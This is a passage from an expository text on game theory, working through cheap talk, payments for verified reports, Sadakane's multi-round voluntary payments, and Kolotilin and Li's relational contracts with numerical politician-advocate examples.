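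In Example A, their formula puts the cutoff at exactly 0.2:

- Below 0.2 the advocate reports the state exactly. The politician pays 0.05 if it is 0, and the payment falls steadily to 0.01 as the state approaches 0.2.
- Between 0.2 and 0.4 he says "fairly low" and receives nothing. She chooses 0.3.
- Above 0.4 he says "high" and receives nothing. She chooses 0.7.

An advocate in state 0.2 wants a decision of 0.3, and reporting "fairly low" gets him that. An exact report lowers his payoff from the decision by 0.01, and the payment of 0.01 makes up for it. The receiver's expected payoff is about −0.025, because she loses 0.019 from imprecision and pays 0.006 on average. Both players do better than with talk alone, and the advocate's payoff is now −0.023.

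#### Why she never pays for a vague report

An advocate who burns money to prove his reports can save some of it by being vague, but vagueness costs a paying receiver more if she also buys exact reports about higher states. Suppose she buys exact reports below 0.4 and above 0.6 but accepts one message for the states in between. She has to pay 0.11 for that message, while exact reports from the same range would cost her 0.1 on average and tell her more. So it never makes sense to buy exact reports about states above a vague range.

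The receiver could also pay for reports in the vague ranges at the top. A small payment for "fairly low" would move the boundary at 0.4 upwards and make talk more precise. But it would also make "fairly low" more attractive to an advocate just below 0.2, so the receiver would have to raise every payment for an exact report by the same amount. Krishna and Morgan show that this extra cost always outweighs the gain in precision.

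Krishna and Morgan needed a separate argument for their claim that no contract does better. Theorists usually rely on the revelation principle, which lets them find the best contract by considering only those in which the informed party truthfully reports the state. The principle is valid when the contract fixes decisions as well as payments, but it can fail when the receiver remains free to choose her decision. In Krishna and Morgan's counterexample, there are two states, 1/4 and 3/4, and the bias is 1/6. A contract with three messages, which pay the sender 1/6, 7/48 and 0, makes the sender willing to use the middle message half the time in each state. The receiver then makes three different decisions, while a contract with one message per state can produce only two. They prove that one message per state is enough when the state can take any value between 0 and 1, because the sender then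 brings about only one decision in almost every state.

#### When a contract is worth having

As the bias grows, the share of states in which the receiver buys exact reports falls from 0.25 at a bias of 0.0625 to about 0.19 at 0.125, rises back to 0.25 at 0.1875, and then falls to zero at 0.5. The share rises and falls because the precision of free talk just above the cutoff affects the price of exact reports below it.

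The contract helps the receiver most when the bias is moderate. Talk alone already conveys most of the useful information when the bias is small, and when it is large the receiver would have to pay too much for truthful reports. At a bias of 0.25, where talk alone conveys nothing, the best contract raises her payoff from −0.083 to about −0.061. At a bias of 0.5 or more, she does best by offering no contract.

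The politician often does better by simply handing the decision to the advocate than by using even the best contract. If she commits herself not to interfere, he chooses θ + b and her payoff is −b², or −0.01 in Example A. Krishna and Morgan credit Ottaviani with showing in 2000 that such delegation is better for her than paying for full revelation. They find that it is also better than their optimal contract unless the bias is above about 0.244.

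If the contract can bind her decision as well as her payments, she hardly uses money, because she loses less by giving way on the decision than by paying the advocate to tell the truth. In Example A, the best such contract pays him only in states below 0.1, and never more than 0.0075. It gives him his favourite decision in states between 0.1 and 0.8, and it caps the decision at 0.9. Her payoff is −0.0085.

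A receiver who cannot fine an adviser may still be able to inconvenience him. *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2017) studies a principal who lets an informed agent choose the action and can impose burdens on him that benefit nobody, such as bureaucratic procedures. They show that the best contract can include burdens that vary with the agent's action, even if the principal can also pay him according to his action, under a restriction on those payments. In the gun-control example, the politician might demand more paperwork from the advocate for proposing looser rules.

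If a court can establish the facts afterwards, the receiver can tie her payment to them directly. Geffner gives the example of a technician who earns more from selling a new appliance than from repairing the old one. A customer who promises a tip for a successful repair makes him more willing to recommend it. Geffner proves that, with any finite set of possible decisions, the game has an equilibrium with the highest possible joint payoff if the receiver announces her enforceable promises first and the sender can then add his own. But it can also have equilibria with a lower joint payoff than the players would get without promises.

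### Payment without a contract

Without a court to enforce payment, the politician can still promise the advocate 0.05 for admitting that voters want no change at all. But once he has admitted it, paying him would not tell her anything more or improve her decision, so she keeps the money. He foresees this and talks as if she had promised nothing. Voluntary payments by the receiver therefore have no effect when the sender speaks only once.

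In *Multistage information transmission with voluntary monetary transfers*, Sadakane (2023) lets the sender and receiver talk in several rounds before the receiver makes her single decision. In each round the sender sends a message, and the receiver then pays him any amount she likes, including nothing. He reveals a little information at a time and continues only if she pays. Otherwise he babbles from then on. Sadakane calls the information he holds back a hostage.

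The two players may now value money differently. The politician's payoff is still −(d − θ)² minus what she pays. The advocate's is −s(d − θ − b)² plus what he receives, where s is how much he cares about the decision relative to money. For example, a consultant who cares mainly about his fee has a small s. The payments needed to keep the advocate honest shrink in proportion to s, while the information is worth as much to the politician as before.

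#### Example A in two rounds

Suppose the bias is still 0.1 but the advocate's weight is 0.05, so a given miss in the decision bothers him only a twentieth as much as it bothers the politician. They can then proceed as follows:

1. The advocate says whether the state is above or below 0.7.
2. If he says "above", she pays nothing and chooses 0.85, and he reveals nothing more.
3. If he says "below", she pays him about 0.0069.
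4. Once she has paid, he says whether the state is below or above 0.15, and she chooses 0.075 or 0.425.
5. If she has not paid, he babbles, and she chooses 0.35.

No payment follows the advocate's last message, so it must be credible as cheap talk. It divides the states below 0.7 into two intervals, of lengths 0.15 and 0.55, which differ by four times the bias, as cheap talk requires. An advocate in state 0.15 wants a decision of 0.25, and the receiver's decisions for the two intervals both miss that by 0.175.

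The payment has to make the sender indifferent between the two reports in state 0.7, where he wants a decision of 0.8. If he says "above", the decision is 0.85, which misses by 0.05 and, with his weight of 0.05, gives him a loss of 0.000125. If he says "below", he will then say that the state is above 0.15, and the decision will be 0.425, which misses by 0.375 and gives him a loss of 0.00703. A payment of 0.00691 for saying "below" reduces that loss to the same 0.000125. He prefers to say "above" in higher states and to say "below" and take the payment in lower ones.

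After hearing "below", the politician knows only that the state is below 0.7. If she refuses to pay, her expected loss is 0.7²/12, or 0.0408. If she pays, he will tell her which of the two intervals contains the state, and her expected loss falls to 0.0202. The answer is worth 0.0206 to her, about three times the payment.

This arrangement has three intervals, one more than is possible in Example A without money. The politician's expected payoff is about −0.021 (a loss of 0.0164 from reduced precision and 0.0048 from payments), compared with −0.031 from talk alone. The advocate's payoff also rises, from −0.002 to 0.0035. Sadakane shows that, with squared losses and equally likely states, any arrangement that gives the receiver a higher payoff than the best talk equilibrium also gives the sender a higher payoff.

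Boundaries other than 0.7 can also work. If the advocate's first message divides the states at 0.58, the politician's payoff is about −0.019, the highest she can get from two rounds of this kind.

Sadakane's earlier discussion paper gives the condition for such a three-interval arrangement when the bias is between 1/12 and 1/4:

s < (1 − 4b)/(1 + 12b).

In Example A the limit is about 0.27. An advocate who cared about the decision as much as the politician does would want more money for admitting "below" than she would pay for his next answer. Just under the limit the arrangement is possible, but it costs the politician more than it is worth, so she would do better with plain talk.

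#### How credible is the threat?

The scheme survives a fixed number of rounds, even though she has no reason to pay in the last one. Normally that would remove her reason to pay in the round before, and so on back to the start. Here, though, the last message can be either informative or meaningless. Both are equilibria of the talk that remains after her last payment, and which one the players use can depend on whether she has paid. Benoît and Krishna used the same idea in 1985 to sustain cooperation in games with a known end.

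The scheme therefore works only if cheap talk alone can convey some information, which in the standard case requires a bias below 1/4. With a bias of 0.3 and equal weights, an enforceable contract would still help the receiver, but voluntary payments cannot, because the sender has nothing credible to tell her after she has paid.

The threat of babbling is also open to doubt, because once the receiver has refused to pay, both players would on average do better with informative talk. Chen and colleagues' test for plausible equilibria also rejects babbling here. If the players always returned to informative talk, she would get the second answer whether or not she paid, so she would not pay. Sadakane's equilibria therefore depend on both players expecting a broken promise to end useful conversation. That expectation is plausible between an informant and a handler who has cheated him, but the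 theory does not guarantee it.

### Why the sender starts at the end he favours

In the two-round example, the advocate wants her to believe the state is high. He first says whether it is, and gives the details of the low states last. Suppose he instead began by saying whether the state was below some low boundary.

If the sender said "below", he would have nothing more to tell the receiver, and she would have no reason to pay him. If he said "above", he could withhold the rest until she paid. But that payment would reward him for saying the state is not low, which he is already tempted to say when it is low.

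This order fails in Example A. Let the lowest of three intervals have length ℓ. The two upper intervals follow her last payment, so the top one must be exactly 0.4 longer than the middle one. If she pays after "above", the middle interval must be more than 0.4 longer than the lowest, because only then would an advocate at the boundary between them need money to say "above". The three lengths therefore add up to more than 3ℓ + 1.2, but they must fit between 0 and 1. Sadakane proves that this order also fails for every bias between 1/12 and 1/4.

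With any number of intervals, the sender should reveal them in order of what they earn him, starting with the one that earns him least. At least two intervals must share the highest total payment, so that he still has something to reveal after the receiver has paid it. Sadakane shows that any division of the states that meets this condition is possible if there are enough rounds and the sender cares little enough about the decision. In the equilibria Sadakane constructs for longer conversations, the total payment falls as the state rises. Sadakane conjectures that this is always true of the receiver's best equilibrium.

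A company's budget can work this way. A divisional manager who wants to expand will be inclined to overstate demand for a product. Headquarters can promise him extra money to rebuild the business if he admits that demand is weak, but it might break that promise once it knew everything. The manager can protect himself by first admitting only that demand is not strong, then explaining how weak it is once the money arrives. Whether a police informant asks for money can also be informative, because an enemy of the suspect may be willing to help for nothing.

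### Why something always stays hidden

The advocate can add more rounds and reveal the state in smaller steps, but he can never reveal it completely. If he did, the total payment would have to be higher in every lower state, as in the contract for full revelation.

In state 0.5, the politician makes her last payment only if she still expects to learn something, so what she has heard by then must also be consistent with some other state. Up to that point she has paid the same amount in both states. She pays nothing more in state 0.5, but the totals must differ, so she must pay again later in the other state. The same reasoning applies to her last payment in that other state, so there must be a third state in which she pays later still. Each step of the argument requires a later round, and eventually no rounds are left.

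In the standard case, Sadakane proves the stronger result that every equilibrium divides the states into a finite number of intervals. The hostage also sets a limit on how well the receiver can do. At least two intervals have to earn the sender the same total payment. When two reports earn the same, the one about higher states must cover an interval at least 4b longer, for the same reason as under plain talk. So at least one interval is longer than 4b, and that interval alone costs her more than

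(4b)³/12 = 16b³/3.

In Example A this is about 0.0053. However many rounds they use, her payoff stays below −0.0053.

### Many rounds, and the alternatives

Sadakane gets close to this limit by combining the two-round scheme with the optimal contract. In the first round, the sender says whether the state lies in a vague range at the top, and the receiver pays him nothing for this report. If it does not, he works down through the middle states in thin slices, and she makes a small payment each time he says that the state is lower still. When he reaches the bottom, she makes a final, larger payment, and he tells her which of the remaining intervals contains the state.

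With many rounds, the slices become so thin that she learns the middle states almost exactly. As in the contract, the range at the top stays vague because exact reports there would raise every payment for lower states. The intervals at the bottom leave a final answer worth paying for. Without one, she would not make the last payment, and the earlier payments would then fail too. However, these intervals make her decisions in the low states less precise, and she also pays more for them.

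Her payoff comes arbitrarily close to −16b³/3 under three conditions:

- The bias is below 1/4.
- The conversation has enough rounds.
- The sender cares little enough about the decision compared with money.

The last condition is demanding. Even with unlimited rounds, Sadakane's arrangement gives the politician in Example A a payoff of about −0.0125 when the advocate's weight is 0.05, and about −0.0068 when it is 0.01.

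Three arrangements without payments serve as benchmarks. Under mediation, a neutral third party hears the sender and gives the receiver a recommendation, which she is free to ignore. The third party follows a rule fixed in advance, which may include deliberate noise. Under delegation, the sender makes the decision. Under arbitration, the third party's recommendation binds the receiver. Goltsman and colleagues showed in 2009 that the receiver's payoff is −b(1 − b)/3 under the best mediation and −b²(1 − 4b/3) under the best arbitration.

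| Example A, b = 0.1 | What has to be binding | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talk alone | Nothing | −0.031 |
| Best mediation | The mediator's rule | −0.030 |
| Best payment contract, equal weights | Her payments | −0.025 |
| Voluntary payments, two rounds (boundaries 0.15 and 0.7), s = 0.05 | Nothing | −0.021 |
| Voluntary payments, many rounds, s = 0.05 | Nothing | −0.0125 |
| Delegation | Her promise not to interfere | −0.010 |
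| Best arbitration | The arbitrator's decision | −0.0087 |
| Voluntary payments, many rounds, s = 0.01 | Nothing | −0.0068 |
| Voluntary payments, limit of many rounds and small s | Nothing | −0.0053 |
| Best payment contract, s = 0.05 | Her payments | −0.0043 |

The weight s affects only the rows with payments. A mediator or arbitrator controls the sender through the decision itself, so the sender's value for money makes no difference. Payments let the receiver take advantage of a sender who cares more about his fee than about policy. The limit of voluntary payments beats delegation when the bias is below 3/16 and arbitration when it is below 3/20. In Example A, an advocate with a weight of 0.05 still cares too much about the decision for payments to beat either, and the politician would do better to let him decide, if she could commit to that.

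The two rows for a weight of 0.05, one with many rounds and one with a contract, show how much a politician gains from a contract that a court will enforce. With the contract, she would buy exact reports of every state below about 0.82 and lose only 0.0043. With many rounds but no contract, she loses about three times as much, nearly all of it because of the hostage at the bottom.

When the bias is small, being able to enforce a contract in court matters much less, because the loss from the hostage shrinks with the cube of the bias, while the receiver's total loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the bias. Sadakane proves that, for any weight s, voluntary payments over enough rounds do better than the best mediation once the bias is small enough. With equal weights, the receiver's loss approaches b/4, as under the contract, compared with b/3 under mediation or plain talk. But a sender with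 equal weight demands larger payments, and the hostage needs at least four intervals to make them worthwhile. These intervals have to fit into the quarter of the states in which the receiver would pay under the contract, so this construction works only when the bias is below about 0.01.

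## How much the future can bind the receiver's decision

In a single meeting without a contract, the politician makes the decision she likes best given what she has learned, whatever the advocate pays her. If they expect to meet again, he can make their later dealings depend on what she decides today.

The agreement holds if the politician gains less by breaking it today than the two of them would lose afterwards. Kolotilin and Li turn this comparison into an exact condition.

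### The repeated game

Kolotilin and Li let the same two players meet over and over, with no last meeting. Each period has five steps:

1. Before anyone knows the state, either player may pay the other (the ex-ante transfer).
2. Chance draws a new state, unrelated to earlier ones, and only the sender sees it.
3. The sender sends a message, and either player may pay the other (the interim transfer).
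4. The receiver makes her decision, which both players observe.
5. Either player may pay the other again (the ex-post transfer).

Nobody can force a player to make or accept a payment. Both players multiply next period's payoffs by the discount factor δ, those of the period after by δ², and so on. A gain of 1 in every future period is therefore worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), today. This is 1 when δ = 0.5 and 9 when δ = 0.9.

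The receiver never learns the state or observes her own payoff, so she cannot check the advocate's past reports against the facts and stop trusting him if he lied. His incentive to be honest has to come from what he pays when he reports.

The arrangement relies on the receiver's decision being public. Kolotilin and Li point out that if the sender could not see it, the receiver would always choose the decision she prefers, however long the relationship lasted.

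### Example B: an advocate with a cause

In Example A, a discount factor as low as 0.015 is enough to deter the politician from choosing her own favourite, θ, over the decision that maximizes the pair's joint payoff. That decision is halfway between their favourites, at θ + 0.05, so she gains only 0.05² = 0.0025 by choosing θ. If they fell back on babbling after a breach, their joint payoff would drop by about 0.172 in every later meeting.

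Example B has a sharper conflict, like the one with Kolotilin and Li's ideologue. All states between 0 and 1 are again equally likely, and the politician still wants d = θ. The advocate now wants d = 1 + θ/5, so his favourite decision rises only a fifth as fast as the state. On this scale, 1 is the loosest policy that voters could want, and decisions can go beyond it. The payoffs before any transfers are

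politician: ¼(θd − d²/2)

advocate: ¾((1 + θ/5)d − d²/2).

Apart from a term that no decision can change, each player loses half the squared distance between the decision and their favourite, multiplied by their weight. The advocate's weight is three times the politician's, so he loses three times as much when the decision is equally far from his favourite.

Adding the two payoffs gives (0.75 + 0.4θ)d − d²/2. This is largest at

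d = 0.75 + 0.4θ,

which is the first-best decision, the one that maximizes the joint payoff. It lies nearer to the advocate's favourite because he cares more.

| State | She wants | He wants | First best | What she gains by taking her favourite instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 0.003 |

The two players are furthest apart when voters want no deregulation. The last column shows the receiver's temptation, which is ⅛ of the squared distance between the first-best decision and the decision she prefers. In state 0, the temptation is 0.75²/8, or about 0.07.

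Talk alone conveys no information in this example. The politician never chooses more than 1 on her own, and the advocate never wants less than 1, so he sends whichever message leads to the highest decision. If cooperation breaks down and they return to talk alone, she chooses 0.5 in every period. Their joint payoff is then 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.350, where 0.95 is the average of 0.75 + 0.4θ. At the first best, it is half the average of (0.75 + 0.4θ)², or 0.458. Cooperation therefore raises their joint payoff by 0.108 per period.

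Without payments, the politician would get none of that gain. Her payoff from the decisions falls from 0.031 under babbling to 0.013 at the first best, because the first-best decisions are far from what she wants. The advocate's payoff rises from 0.319 to 0.445, so he has to share the gain with her.

### Agreements that only the parties can enforce

Economists call an agreement of this kind a relational contract. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) traces the term to legal scholars who studied how long-term business partners rely on each other instead of the courts. Watson avoids calling such agreements "informal" because parties often write detailed terms that no court would enforce.

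Most of the theory grew out of the study of employment. A firm can usually tell whether an employee works well but may be unable to prove it to a judge, so neither side can sue over poor work or an unpaid bonus. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, treated the unwritten part of an employment relationship as an equilibrium of the game that firm and worker play after hiring. The firm keeps its promises to protect its reputation among its own employees.

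MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, worked out every pattern of pay and performance that an implicit contract can sustain. In each period of their model, the worker chooses how well to perform, and the firm then decides whether to pay a bonus. If they interacted only once, the firm would keep the bonus, so the worker would make no effort. When they interact repeatedly, both can do better if continuing the relationship is worth enough to them.

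How much the future can bind the receiver's decision depends on the total that the two would lose by separating, not on how that total is divided between them. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment: Thirty Years On* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 2023) explains why. If the worker receives the gains from continuing, as a wage he could not get elsewhere, he works hard to keep the job. If the firm receives them, it pays the bonus to keep the worker, and he works hard for the bonus. The division therefore affects only whether the reward for hard work comes as a higher wage or a bonus.

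The politician is in the worker's position. She does something that leaves her slightly worse off and benefits the advocate a lot, and he voluntarily pays her for it.

Levin added private information in 2003, and in one version of his model the worker knows how costly effort is in the current period but the firm does not. According to MacLeod and Malcomson's summary, when the relationship is not valuable enough to sustain efficient performance, the best agreement has workers with a range of costs all perform at the same level. Levin's worker both has the private information and takes the action. Kolotilin and Li split these roles between a sender and a receiver, so what the sender reveals changes what the receiver wants to do.

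### Why the same plan works in every period

An agreement in a repeated game could be very complicated. The receiver might make a decision she dislikes today in return for the one she prefers next time, and the sender would have to remember what he owed her. Levin showed that the parties don't need to keep track of such favors if they can pay each other, and Kolotilin and Li extend his result to advice.

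Example B shows why it is better for the advocate to reward the politician with money than with a future decision. Suppose he lets her take her favourite decision in one future meeting instead of the first best. On average, this raises her payoff by 0.029 and lowers his by 0.145. Paying her 0.029 would benefit her just as much and lower his payoff by only a fifth as much.

The general argument starts from an agreement with the highest possible joint payoff. As long as nobody has broken it, the players never gain from letting their future joint payoff fall below the maximum. They could remove any shortfall and share the gain, which would give both of them a stronger reason to continue. So only the division of the future payoff can depend on past messages and decisions. If the sender would get 0.02 more in the future after one message than after another, the players can replace that difference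 with an immediate payment worth 0.02. Once they have replaced every such difference, the future is the same after every message, and they can follow the same plan in every period.

Economists call an equilibrium stationary if the rules for messages, decisions and payments stay the same from one period to the next. The message, the decision and the amount paid still change with the state.

Bargaining over shares of the joint payoff does not affect the advice. All the best equilibria have the same joint payoff, and the players need only change the first upfront payment to divide it in any way that leaves each at least as well off as after a breach. A politician in a strong bargaining position gets more money, but she hears the same reports and makes the same decisions.

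The argument requires that each player value an extra unit of money equally however much they already have, that neither run out of money, and that no court enforce any terms of their agreement. Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, give the last of these as a condition of the earlier results and study long-term contracts in which a court enforces some terms. Goldlücke and Kranz (2012), in *Infinitely repeated games with public monitoring and monetary transfers*, show that simple stationary equilibria are enough even when the players see only noisy public signals of each other's actions.

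### What the sender's honesty requires

Kolotilin and Li prove that the players can sustain a plan in a stationary equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions, one for the sender and one for the receiver.

The sender's condition is that the decision never falls as the state rises. To see why, take two states, θ₁ and a higher one θ₂, and suppose that honest reports lead to decisions d₁ and d₂. The advocate pays some extra amount for the second report (a negative amount if it is cheaper). He tells the truth in both states only if

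- in state θ₁, the switch from d₁ to d₂ is worth no more to him than the extra payment, and
- in state θ₂, it is worth at least as much as the extra payment.

So the switch must be worth at least as much to him in the higher state as in the lower one. In Example B, the difference between the two values is

0.15(θ₂ − θ₁)(d₂ − d₁),

which is negative if d₂ is below d₁. No payments could then keep him honest in both states.

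If the decision never falls, the interim payments that prove his reports in a single meeting will work here too. The only change is that the schedule now has to reflect the agreed decisions instead of the receiver's favourites. For the first-best decisions in Example B, a report of θ costs the advocate

0.075θ − 0.03θ².

The sender pays nothing in state 0, 0.045 in state 1, and 0.0275 on average. If he misreports the state by x, he is worse off by 0.03x².

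The politician pays much less for honest reports than he would in a single meeting, where he would choose d = θ and exact reports would cost him 0.275 on average, ten times as much. At the first best, the decision is already close to what the sender wants and rises more slowly with the sender's report, so the sender has less to gain by exaggerating.

### What the receiver's compliance requires

The receiver complies if her temptation is no larger than the reward she expects for complying. Part of that reward can be a payment, T, that the advocate makes after seeing the agreed decision. The rest is what she would lose in later periods by breaking the agreement. The present value of that loss is G for her and H for him.

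1. The politician takes the agreed decision if her temptation is at most T + G.
2. The advocate then pays T, instead of keeping the money and ending the cooperation, if T is at most H.
3. A payment that meets both requirements exists exactly when the temptation is at most G + H.

The sum G + H is the net discounted surplus, L. Write v for the joint payoff per period under the agreement, and v_S and v_R for what the sender and the receiver get per period after a breach. Then

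L = δ/(1 − δ) × (v − v_S − v_R).

The receiver's temptation must not exceed L after any message the sender might send. This is MacLeod and Malcomson's result applied to advice, and again only the total matters.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and the pair in Example B split the gain from cooperation equally. Each then expects future gains worth 0.054. In state 0 the politician's temptation is 0.070, so her own share is too small to keep her to the agreement. The advocate can make up the difference by paying her 0.02 whenever she has taken the agreed decision. He is willing to pay because he would lose 0.054 if he stopped. The payment is the same in every state, so it does not affect what he reports. He could equally well add it to the next period's upfront payment, adjusted for the delay.

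Kolotilin and Li's proof uses an even simpler arrangement, in which the receiver gets the whole gain and needs no ex-post payment. In Example B it works out as follows, with babbling after any breach:

| Average payoff per period | Politician | Advocate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.031 | 0.319 | 0.350 |
| First-best decisions, before payments | 0.013 | 0.445 | 0.458 |
| After his payments for reports (0.0275 on average) | 0.040 | 0.418 | 0.458 |
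| After he also pays 0.099 upfront | 0.139 | 0.319 | 0.458 |

The advocate gets exactly what babbling would give him, so he has no future gains to lose. He is still honest because of what each report costs, just as he would be in a single meeting.

#### Why the two problems do not interfere

The payments for reports do not weaken the politician's commitment. She receives the interim payment before she decides and keeps it whatever she does, so a payment of 0.045 leaves her exactly as tempted to break her commitment as no payment would.

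In Kolotilin and Li's model, the value of the future relationship is not needed to keep the sender honest, so all of it can be used to hold the receiver to better decisions. They contrast this with Alonso and Matouschek's 2007 model of repeated advice without payments, in which the receiver has to use her decisions to encourage the sender to talk.

### Leeway

The receiver's condition has a simple geometric form when payoffs are quadratic. If her weight is λ, a decision at distance x from her favourite costs her λx²/2. She will accept it as long as this is at most L, which means that x can be at most

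ℓ = √(2L/λ).

Kolotilin and Li call this distance the relational leeway. It does not depend on the state or the message. In Example B, where λ is ¼, the leeway is √(8L).

Kolotilin and Li's formula omits the 2 in both the preprint and the published article, although the 2 follows from the payoffs they state. The omission only rescales the leeway, so it does not affect their general conclusions, but it does change numerical results. Without the 2, the discount factor that Example B requires for the first best would be 0.57 instead of 0.39.

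The second-best decision is the best decision the players can sustain after a given message. If the first best lies within the leeway, the receiver chooses it. Otherwise she goes as far towards it as the leeway allows. After an exact report of θ in Example B, she therefore chooses the lower of 0.75 + 0.4θ and θ + ℓ.

A small leeway keeps the receiver from the first-best decision only in some states. The first best is 0.75 away from her favourite decision in state 0 and only 0.15 away in state 1. With a leeway of 0.45, she would take the first-best decision in every state above 0.5 and fall short of it in every state below. Kolotilin and Li call the states in which she cannot reach the first best "high-conflict" states.

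### How patient the players have to be

To sustain the first best in every state, the leeway has to be at least 0.75, so L has to be at least 0.0703. Cooperation adds 0.1079 to the joint payoff in each period. The condition is therefore

δ/(1 − δ) × 0.1079 ≥ 0.0703,

which gives a discount factor of at least 0.39.

This requirement is modest. A discount factor can also represent the chance that the relationship survives until the next meeting. Even if the politician had a 60 per cent chance of losing her seat after each decision, she would keep to the agreement because of the prospect of the next decision. MacLeod and Malcomson note that high interest rates and the risk that a government will seize assets can also lower discount factors, and warn that relational contracts can achieve little where such problems are severe.

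When δ is below 0.39, the leeway depends partly on itself. It determines how good the decisions are, and the decisions determine the value of the relationship, which in turn determines the leeway. Suppose δ is 0.3 and the advocate still reports every state exactly. If all decisions were first best, L would be 0.0463 and the leeway 0.608. That is too little for the lowest states, so the decisions there are slightly worse, which makes the relationship worth slightly less and reduces the leeway to 0.606. The politician then falls short of the first best in states below 0.24, and in state 0 she chooses 0.606 instead of 0.75.

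The pair lose less than 0.001 per period from this, because the decisions that fall short of the first best are rare and still close to it. When δ is 0.1, the leeway is only 0.26, so the receiver falls short in about four fifths of states and the pair lose 0.033 per period, almost a third of what cooperation could add. These figures assume exact reports, which are not the best choice for this pair once some states are high-conflict.

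#### When the last meeting is known

MacLeod and Malcomson assumed that firm and worker live for ever, because a known last period would undo their agreement from the end backwards.

Advice is less fragile because the last exchange can have more than one equilibrium, which is also why Sadakane's paid conversations survive a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the pair in Example A know that they will meet exactly twice. In the second meeting, the politician will choose her own favourite decision whatever happens. But the advocate may either prove his reports with payments, which gives her 0.100 on average, or babble, which gives her −0.083. If his choice depends on her first decision, she could lose 0.183 by breaking the agreement, far more than the 0.0025 she could gain.

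#### Whether the players would carry out the threat

The threat of babbling after a breach is open to doubt here, as in Sadakane's scheme, because both players would gain by forgetting the breach and cooperating again. MacLeod and Malcomson describe this as a tension in the whole theory, since rational parties should ignore a past breach as they would a sunk cost.

They credit van Damme with a solution for the prisoner's dilemma and Levin with applying it to relational contracts. After a breach, the players keep cooperating, but on terms that give all the future gains to the player who kept the agreement. In Example B, a politician who broke the agreement would have to pay the advocate everything she stood to gain from resuming cooperation, leaving her no better off than under permanent babbling. The advocate would lose by forgiving her, so they would no longer both want to renegotiate. This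 works because payments can shift the gains without reducing them. MacLeod and Malcomson note that if one of the players is risk-averse, there may be no agreement that survives renegotiation.

Some equilibria also leave the advocate worse off than babbling does. By using one of them as the punishment, the pair could sustain the first best at a discount factor below 0.39.

None of this guarantees that two people who could cooperate will. Babbling in every period is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. MacLeod and Malcomson found the same in the labour market, where firms and workers who do not expect each other to honour an unwritten agreement may never enter one, even if both would gain from it.

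## Choosing how much the sender should reveal

When the politician's leeway is too small to reach the first best in every state, the pair in Example B can gain if the advocate tells her less. With a leeway of 0.6, which corresponds to a net discounted surplus of 0.045, she chooses 0.6 if he reports that voters want no deregulation at all, although the first-best decision is 0.75. If he says only that the state is below 0.4, she chooses 0.8.

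She would refuse to choose 0.8 if she knew the state was 0, because her temptation would be 0.8²/8, or 0.08. But after the vaguer message her favourite decision is 0.2, the average of the states the message covers. A decision of 0.8 is 0.6 away from that, so her temptation is 0.045 and she complies.

But vagueness makes some decisions worse. She also chooses 0.8 when the state is 0.35, although the first best is 0.89 and she would have chosen that if the advocate had told her the state. The pair must therefore decide which states he should report exactly and which he should merge.

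### Decisions first, messages second

Kolotilin and Li show that the players can find their best agreement in two steps:

1. For each message that the sender might send, they find the second-best decision, which is the best one within the receiver's leeway.
2. Taking these decisions as given, they choose the monotone message rule with the highest expected joint payoff.

The steps can be separated even though the sender is honest only if the decision never falls as the state rises. A message about higher states raises both the first-best decision and the highest decision the receiver will accept, so the second-best decision also rises and the sender's condition holds without further adjustment.

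The players also lose nothing by considering only monotone rules. If two messages lead to the same decision, the players can merge them without changing what happens. Each remaining message then covers either a single state or an interval, because the decision never falls as the state rises.

With quadratic payoffs, a message matters only through the average of the states it covers. If that average is m, the politician's favourite decision is m and the first best is 0.75 + 0.4m, just as if the advocate had reported the state m exactly. For example, the message "below 0.4" has the same effect on the politician as an exact report of 0.2.

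One complication is that the leeway depends on the joint payoff, which depends on the message rule. The easiest way to handle this is to choose a leeway, carry out both steps and then calculate the discount factor that would produce that leeway. The calculations below do this, with permanent babbling as the punishment for a breach.

### How payments replace a promise

The second step resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion, where the sender makes a binding promise about what he will disclose.

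Such a promise can help the seller who could gain nothing by burning money. His product is good with probability 0.3, and the buyer buys only if she thinks this probability is at least 0.5. Suppose he can commit to saying "good" whenever the product is good and three sevenths of the time when it is bad. He then says "good" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the products he calls good are in fact good, so the buyer is just willing to buy. He makes a sale 60 per cent of the time, compared with never under talk alone.

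He needs the promise because he would otherwise say "good" every time, and the buyer would stop listening. The advocate has a similar problem. He and the politician may agree that he will report only "below 0.4" when the state is 0.3, but once he sees the poll, he would rather claim that the state is at least 0.4 because that leads to a higher decision.

Interim payments solve this problem. With a leeway of 0.6, the advocate can report "below 0.4" for free, but he pays about 0.019 to report exactly 0.4 and about 0.038 to report 1. With these payments, he keeps to the agreed rule in every state. As before, the politician can return the average payment upfront, so the rule costs the pair nothing.

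The problem differs from ordinary persuasion in two ways. The advocate and the politician choose a policy to maximize their joint payoff, whereas the seller maximizes his own. Also, payments can support only monotone rules, so the second step is a *monotone* persuasion problem. Similar restrictions arise elsewhere for other reasons. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) gives the example of a bank regulator who may be unable to use a stress test that scores weaker banks higher. Grades that sometimes favour worse students would seem unfair, and Kolotilin and Li add that students might underperform on purpose to get them.

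Other arrangements besides voluntary payments can substitute for a promise. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs experiments and chooses which outcome to disclose. The receiver allows for this selection, but the sender can still obtain the same result as under commitment if disclosing nothing would lead to the action the sender likes least. Geffner considers promises of payment that a court can enforce. A sender who randomizes privately over such promises can reproduce a scheme in which he commits to a disclosure policy and also pays the receiver for following his recommendations. The advocate has no verifiable experiments and no court to enforce his promises, so he can use only the prices of his messages.

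### When withholding information helps

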